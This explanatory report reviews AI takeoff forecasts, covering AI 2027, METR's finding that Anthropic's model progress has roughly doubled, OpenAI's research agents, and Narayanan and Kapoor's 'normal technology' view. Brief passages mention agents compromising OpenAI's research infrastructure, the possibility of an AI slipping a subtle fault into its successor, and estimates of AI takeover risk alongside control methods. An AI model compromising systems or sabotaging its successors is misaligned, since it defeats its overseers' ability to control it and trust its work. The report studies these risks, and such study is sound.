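Kokotajlo thus predicted what the models would be able to do more accurately than he predicted politics and factories. This is a good reason to take the first half of *AI 2027* seriously. The earlier essay's success is weaker evidence for the second half, which depends heavily on how governments behave and how quickly robots can build factories. Kokotajlo adds that *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological change, including new kinds of AI design and the intelligence explosion itself.

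### The takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain how AI might get from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about a year without any increase in the computing used for training. For each stage, they estimate how long people would need without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. Suppose people would need *T* years, and the speed-up grows exponentially from *a* to *b* as the work gets done. The stage then takes

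*T* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*) years

The table applies this formula to their central estimates. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the company's average researcher, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Stage | People alone | Speed-up | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 5 months |
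| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

In AI 2027, AI completes 118 years of research in a little over ten months. Each stage is shorter than the one before, even though it contains far more work, because the speed-up grows faster than the amount of work.

The 19 years come from a simple extrapolation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that reaching the level of an average researcher at the company takes ten years of research, and that reaching the level of the best takes five more, which increases the total by half. The next stage is twice as large as the step from average to best, so the total has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. The 95 years extend the same reasoning, with a range from 2.4 years to a million. If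 a superhuman coder appears in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The speed-ups rest on little evidence. Adding up all the ways superhuman researchers could help gave a speed-up of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high. They preferred two estimates based on small surveys, which gave 26 and 24, and treated the agreement as a point in favour of 25. But the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. They based that factor on the answers of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

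### Objections and replies

Some critics argue that if a task takes up 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can never become more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also change which work gets done. If it chose experiments that were three times as informative, research would go three times as fast even if each experiment took as long as before. This answers the objection in principle, but the size of the speedup depends on how much better AI could be than the best people at choosing experiments, which nobody knows.

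A second dispute is about *r*, the returns to software research in Davidson's model. The forecast implies an *r* of about 4, while Davidson used 2 in 2022 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2. He mainly measures how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses abilities that the old methods could not have reached with any amount of computing power. They say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. They are probably right that Davidson's method misses something, but they have no measurement showing that including it would raise *r* by a factor of two or three.

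Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary work throughout the economy. They argue that AI research requires so many different abilities that AI might automate it only after most other jobs. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that companies have both the motive and the data to automate their own research first, and that coding was already among the jobs most exposed to AI. Sales have since supported them on coding, though coding is only part of research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent was earning money at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release.

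In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), the journalist Ross Douthat doubted the speed of the physical changes that follow. Even if a superintelligence designed the perfect robot plumber, manufacturing it would require land, suppliers and permits, all of which people control. Douthat guessed that mass production would take five to ten years. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go much faster, because a president who feared China would set up special zones without the usual rules. This answer depends on a prediction about politics, which was the weakest part of his earlier forecast.

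The forecast also shaped the story less than one might expect. Lifland told Filan that it helped space out the milestones but served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. Moving the takeoff by a year, or doubling its length, would have required too much rewriting.

### How the forecast has changed

When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Slower growth in computing and staff would move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The speed-up of AI research, which the later part of the scenario depends on most, was among the measures that had fallen behind.

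AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the separate forecasts with a single three-stage model. AI automates coding in the first stage and research taste in the second, and the third stage estimates how quickly AI then progresses towards superintelligence. The first stage relies largely on METR's time horizons. A user chooses how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace all the company's programmers, and how quickly the horizon is doubling. The model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, and including it would shorten the takeoff.

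The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would help when it had automated only part of the research. By April 2026, coding agents had improved so quickly that Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. These revisions mostly changed when they expected the takeoff to start. In early 2026, Kokotajlo still expected the step from automated coding to superintelligence to take about one year, and Lifland about two.

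### AI 2040: a deliberate delay

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In its announcement, the group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

World output still grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, despite severe limits that governments have negotiated on AI progress and robot production. That is 70% a year, which doubles output every 16 months. People would find it as hard to keep up with new products as they would in the last years of Christiano's gradual path.

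To enforce the plan's limits, each government only has to be able to check how far the other's AI has advanced and how many robots it is building. Ten more years would give researchers time to learn to explain and check each generation of AI before they allow the next, whereas OpenBrain's staff had weeks. One reader of the announcement objected that the plan assumes political leaders will, by 2028, accept the view of superintelligence behind it. The reader thought leaders who did accept it would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands.

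## AI research inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: how fast it is speeding up

The second half of *AI 2027* depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2025 this speed-up was smaller than the scenario predicted, but by autumn 2026 it was probably larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is likely improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is now the main reason.

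### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as "employee-like access". Anthropic could still turn down requests, and METR neither asked for nor got direct access to the unreleased models.

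The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024.

| Calculation | Progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
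| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers pooled | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in almost two. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what METR assumes about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with hardly any acceleration.

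METR suggests two explanations for the lower pooled figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, making the later rise look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case the pooled figure is a poor guide to Anthropic. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR is having similar trouble with its own tests.

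The unreleased models make a steady acceleration more plausible, because several that are newer than Claude Mythos lie on the steeper line, which is hard to explain with a single step up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made one such step with Mythos and then continued at the old rate.

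METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring had probably mattered most. AI was still mostly helping people do research and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

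Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It told METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR's most important judgement, that the true figure is near 2 rather than near 1.1, rests partly on the redacted evidence, so readers cannot fully check it.

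The public also found out late. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said the factor could plausibly exceed 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. If the pace of progress has doubled, a three-month delay in telling the public covers as much progress as six months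 used to.

### Why twice the progress takes ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling each researcher's work. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

AI progress comes from more computing and from better algorithms. If computing keeps growing at the old rate, any speedup has to come from algorithms. Cotra thinks algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. That range is right if they supplied between half and two thirds of the earlier progress. To allow for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3.

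Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simplest formula, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. With no extra computing power, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses that the speed-up for October 2026 is about tenfold. She compares this to a bubble in which every Anthropic researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring more people, however many.

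In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. The agreement with Cotra's figure is mildly reassuring, but her method squares an uncertain number. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in the pooled estimate, the same steps give a labour speed-up of about 3, before any allowance for the easy ideas running out.

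### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about what its researchers hand over to AI. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Before June 2026, its agents had worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day.

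OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November, by which time the median had reached $2,400 a day. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

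Research projects consist of many such tasks in a row. If a project needs five of them and each has an independent 46% chance of success, agents will finish the whole project without help only 2% of the time. This helps explain why humans still step in so often. Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

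A study from October 2026 suggests that judgement about which experiments to run will not be the last thing researchers hand over to AI. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and to 24 recruited experts. Each contestant designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so coding skill made no difference. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. AI's efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

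This bears on the objection that a shortage of chips for experiments will stop a software explosion. A company whose AI learns 2.3 times as much from each experiment is in roughly the same position as one with 2.3 times as many chips to experiment on. It also supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument that AI could make up for slow experiments by choosing better ones. The evidence is limited because the eight set tasks don't include deciding which problem deserves a year of the company's chips.

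### How forecasters responded

Five days after METR's assessment appeared, the AI Futures Project sharply changed its forecasts. Less than three months earlier, it had reported that they had hardly changed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimates that progress is twice as fast and that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is 1.74), which puts actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4%.

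The group mainly forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning AI that would be more useful to a company than the best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
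| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods extend a recent trend roughly linearly. They leave out the effect of further automation on the pace of research, so their forecasts may be too slow if the feedback loop is real. The last method includes this effect. The group runs its model many times with different assumptions and discards every run that doesn't match METR's estimate. If the runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gives later dates.

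All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than the top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use figures from METR or Anthropic. When filtering keeps fewer than 4% of the model's runs, those runs may be right, but the observation used to filter them, or the model itself, may also be wrong. The group looked for errors in its model and reached no strong conclusion.

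The result depends heavily on which of METR's figures one uses. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the pooled figure would hardly have surprised him. Even the higher figure did not surprise Mowshowitz, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

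All these dates assume that nobody slows down, but restricting work on one model may not slow a company much. After OpenAI found in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It then restricted work on its Astra model, whose share of the chips fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

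### Reasons to expect something slower

METR's evidence covers well-specified tasks, where somebody can grade the result. Companies can train AI on such tasks directly. Training it to judge whether a strange result is worth pursuing is harder, because it may take months for anyone to learn the right answer. AI could be improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks and much less quickly at this kind of judgment.

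Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks. With a substitution figure from *GATE*, his model implies that even unlimited AI labour can speed up research work tenfold only if AI does at least 59% of the tasks. People could therefore still be doing as much as 41% of the tasks at a company with Cotra's tenfold speed-up. If nobody can grade those tasks, AI may take them over slowly, and until it does, the speed-up cannot go much higher. A hundredfold speed-up would require AI to do 83% of the tasks.

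A speed-up that stops growing also fades. In the model behind Davidson's *r*, each improvement takes more cumulative effort than the last. Suppose AI suddenly multiplies a company's research effort by *m* and then gets no better, while the effort otherwise keeps growing as before. Once that ordinary growth has multiplied the effort by *G*, software progress, compared with its old pace, is

*mG* / (1 + *m*(*G* − 1))

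If labour grows tenfold while the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed, *m* is about 3. If *G* is 2.4 after a year, which matches the recent growth in staff at leading companies, software progress falls from 3 times the old pace to 1.4 times after one year and 1.1 times after two. The result is the same for any *r*. On this reading, the speed-up in 2026 would be a one-off gain from automating the easier half of research, and by 2028 the pace would look fairly ordinary.

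The case for expecting faster progress is that AI is still improving. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, and *TasteVal* found rapid gains in the kind of judgement that should lag if this argument is right. But Jaffe and Sherburn could measure those gains only because they could score the results, so their study provides little evidence about work that nobody knows how to score. The 25% success rate on code for running finished models is probably a better indicator to watch than the 46% average. If the weakest categories catch up over the next year, the slower reading will become hard to defend.

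### An economy that has barely noticed

Axios (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that spending on the AI build-out helped American growth in the summer. Building a data centre adds to output even if the AI inside it is never useful, so productivity is the better sign of what AI contributes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work than a year earlier.

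| | Growth a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| US output, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 16 |
| US output per hour of work | 2.1% | 33 |
| World output | About 3% | 23 |
| Rate needed for a four-year doubling | 19% | 4 |

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so overall growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

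Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. In his simple model of human plus AI output, AI output that tripled every year would just pass, but 8-fold growth would fail. With 8-fold growth, AI would produce only a sixth as much as people when the first one-year doubling began, and world output would have grown by only about 30% in the four years before. By November 2026, Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) had raised the question of why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. People usually take slower revenue growth as a sign that a takeoff is less likely, but it also makes any takeoff that does happen more likely to count as slow.

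Progress inside the AI labs has outpaced growth in economic output, as several of the scenarios expected. Davidson thought the economy might look fairly normal while AI research was changing completely. In *AI 2027*, unemployment has barely changed by the time AI is doing most of OpenBrain's research. Yudkowsky expected ordinary economic growth until the very end, and Kokotajlo warned that AI's effects might not appear in economic output until it was too late to matter. Ege Erdil expected AI to spread through most other jobs before it automated AI research, and the order of events so far is evidence against that prediction.

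The evidence for acceleration comes almost entirely from inside the AI companies. The fact that the economy still looks normal is not by itself evidence that a fast takeoff is coming, because it would look much the same at this stage if AI were never going to do much for growth, and statisticians would struggle to tell the difference.

### How much of the 2018 argument survives

In Patel's interview, Christiano says there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was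 speaking for himself.

Much of *Takeoff speeds* fits the new forecast, though the forecast may sound like a conversion to Yudkowsky's side. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that is great at it, and METR seems to have found a company in the middle of the mediocre stage. In 2021 he gave an example in which each doubling comes faster than the last. If that example started in October 2026, with research already twice as fast, research would be four times as fast by April 2027 and eight times as fast by July, and the number of doublings would grow without limit by October. Ord's minimum time for one cycle of the loop would stop the process somewhere before that, and Christiano never offered these numbers as a forecast. Still, the example shows that superintelligence could arrive within a year without any jump in the underlying trend.

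Christiano's claim that slightly weaker AI has nearly as large an effect on the economy needs revising. AI has made Anthropic's researchers several times as fast, but it has not made the rest of the economy grow at even a quarter of the rate his test requires. Companies gave the new abilities to their own researchers first. Christiano now argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. He had hoped that a slow takeoff would give policymakers a few years to respond. In 2026, he doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong, and he thinks companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

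The world could still pass or fail the doubling test. If world output first doubles within a year in the 2030s, there is plenty of time for a four-year doubling to come first. If the one-year doubling begins in January 2029, output would have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028 for the world to pass, after growth of about 3% in both 2025 and 2026. If it begins in January 2028, output would have to grow by 83% in 2027 alone. Christiano once gave less than a 10% chance to takeoffs that fail his test by a wide margin. A superintelligence that arrived in 2027 and immediately went to work on the physical economy would very likely cause such a takeoff.

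## AI as normal technology: decades of adoption with people still in charge

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI companies keep improving their models very quickly. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to spread through society much as those did, with people and institutions still deciding what to do with it. This is their median forecast, given without probabilities, and it leaves out military AI.

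### From a new method to a new way of working

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model, and innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is the decision to use the product, and diffusion is the longer process in which workplaces, laws and habits change around it. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, use software as an example. Language models led to AI code editors, and then individuals started making simple apps for themselves. Extreme personalisation of software would come last.

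New methods can appear suddenly, but turning them into products usually takes real-world experience. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data and then better software. That loop took more than two decades, because a car's mistakes can kill people and developers could expand each round only a little. In other fields, much of what workers know isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat the loop for each industry or even each company. Learning something new about medicines or economic policy can require experiments on people, which societies limit for good reasons.

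Adoption takes time because people have to change how they work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer did, depending on how you adjust for hours of use and the price of a computer.

AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individual people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because simple models are easier to understand and test. One tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

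Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this chain with *AI 2027*, in which a company builds superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think research and everyday use have to advance together.

### How factories went electric

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electric motor as its main historical example. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that ran along the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working.

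*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first electric motors in factories to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. In the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

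The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. In 1901, an engineering professor summarised reports of 20–30% more output from the same machines, floor space and workers. But individual motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity as driving the same machines in a group, and group driving still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

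| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Growth in output per hour over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 15% |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 14% |
| 1909 | 25% | 12% |
| 1919 | About 50% | 72% |
| 1929 | 78% | not given |

The economic historian Paul David (1990) imagined an observer in 1900 remarking that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". By 1919, according to David, electric motors supplied about half of the power driving factory machinery, but Devine's figures for American manufacturing show that productivity growth still hadn't sped up.

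The figures don't separate the effect of electricity from other changes in the 1920s, but they fit the engineers' accounts well. They are a weaker guide to how long AI will take. The owner of a steam-powered factory had to rebuild it to get most of the benefit of electricity, whereas an AI system can use the computers and documents a company already has. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company whose employees paste emails into a chatbot is like the mill owner who attached a motor to the old shafts, because it has adopted the technology without yet reorganising any work around it.

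### Automating the tasks but not the process

Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research work AI does, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion is approaching. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan objected that they were skipping several steps. A company can delegate a task without fully automating it, automate every task in a process without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress.

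His evidence comes from software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, and they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much better off their users are.

Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. He expects people to keep what he calls the interstitial tasks, which are essential but hard to define. For example, AI might write all the code for a bank's new mortgage app, but somebody would still have to discover that the lawyers and the branch staff disagree about what the app is for, and decide whose problem to solve first. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan says people are unlikely to leave such work to AI because of "unknown unknowns".

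This argument is hard to disprove, because once AI can do a piece of interstitial work, one can call that work a specifiable task. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe their worldview as almost tautological and say they state it because it contradicts the superintelligence worldview. But the argument assumes that enough interstitial work will remain to set the overall pace, and that could turn out to be false. Choosing which experiment to run seemed a good example of interstitial work until Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts at it in *TasteVal*.

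In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that events could clearly prove wrong. They think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Why people could still follow the work

In this scenario, people can keep up with AI because the work pauses between AI systems. When one system finishes its part, somebody looks at the result and decides what the next system should do. These handovers slow the work down, but they also let people notice when something has gone wrong. Narayanan calls this human bottleneck a good thing and considers it essential for remaining in control.

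Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to control AI with methods from engineering and computer security. A company can audit a system before using it, give it access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible and have it stop automatically when a measurement passes a safe limit. None of these methods requires anyone to explain how the model works inside. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer them to having a person approve every action, because the person would soon approve everything without reading it. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, just as many factory workers now monitor machines instead of making things by hand.

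People's ability to keep up with AI and check its results would decline least. People would also know roughly what each system was for. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to see far ahead, and compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger jobs from end to end, which would make the work harder to follow and control. The temptation grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a project needs 80 days of work that AI can take over and 20 days of human decisions and checks. At first, cutting out the people saves 20% of the time. Once AI does its part in one day, cutting them out shortens the project from 21 days to one, saving about 95%.

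Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main safeguard against this, with help from regulation, because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. They point out that the self-driving companies Uber and Cruise had worse safety records than Waymo and fell behind it. But they say market forces worked less well for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. AI research inside a company seems closer to social media in this respect. If an AI system introduces a subtle fault into its successor, nobody outside can see it, and the company may not find out until much later.

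### What would break the pattern

The 2025 essay argues that AI's effects will be slow even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. Narayanan has since added a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, he said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI improving itself (Narayanan, 2026). He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

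By September Narayanan was more specific about the danger, writing that people's control could break down if AI builds better AI in a fully closed loop, without human involvement. He thinks regulators should target such loops directly instead of limiting computing power or trying to define superintelligence. He still doubts that a closed loop would necessarily produce superintelligence, because he thinks the remaining bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory.

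He was glad that OpenAI said fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. But according to a post reproduced with Naam's article, discussed below, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that AI's ability to do AI research is the company's top priority by a wide margin. A company could hold both positions and keep people in the process, but it would have to give up some speed when speed mattered most.

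This condition matters a great deal to the forecast. Factories, hospitals and courts can take decades to adopt AI without slowing a loop that runs inside one company's data centres. Anyone who thinks the loop will close soon can accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion and still expect a fast takeoff.

### Doubts about the feedback loop

The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, but doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that progress keeps getting harder, so companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He adds that he could well be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly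 underestimated AI.

We can roughly interpret this estimate using the formula for Fermi's reactor, 1 / (1 − *k*), where *k* is the further progress that each unit of progress makes possible. If the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong for *k* to reach 1, then *k* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds 11–25% to progress.

Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, that there were no signs of acceleration. The AI Futures Project derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from that assessment, which implies a *k* of about 0.41. The loop would then be at least twice as strong as Naam thought, but would still have to become about 2.4 times as strong to sustain itself. This comparison is rough because his actual model is more complicated, but it suggests that METR's result weakens his estimate without refuting his conclusion, and that the conclusion depends on how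 quickly the loop is getting stronger.

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has a different reason. He thinks there is too little evidence that AI could find enough improvements while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on 27 November, Erdil gave a software-only intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median for the automation of all work is 2040.

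For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. By the end of that year, it should be fairly clear whose view is more accurate.

They are closer than these predictions suggest, since both thought that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that the world needs a serious plan either way. If Erdil's 10–20% chance of a software explosion continued at the same yearly rate, which he did not say it would, the chance by late 2040 would be 39–65%. His view therefore allows for an abrupt change much more than Narayanan and Kapoor's does, even though all three predict a fairly ordinary 2027.

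### Quick adopters

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study the reply cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A general chatbot spreads this way because a doctor can consult it as she would a colleague, with no new equipment or training.

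Narayanan and Kapoor answer that wide use can still be shallow, as the small share of working hours showed. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Both points are fair. The lawyers' figures show that adoption can be quick, but they provide little evidence about diffusion, the part that took decades in the factories.

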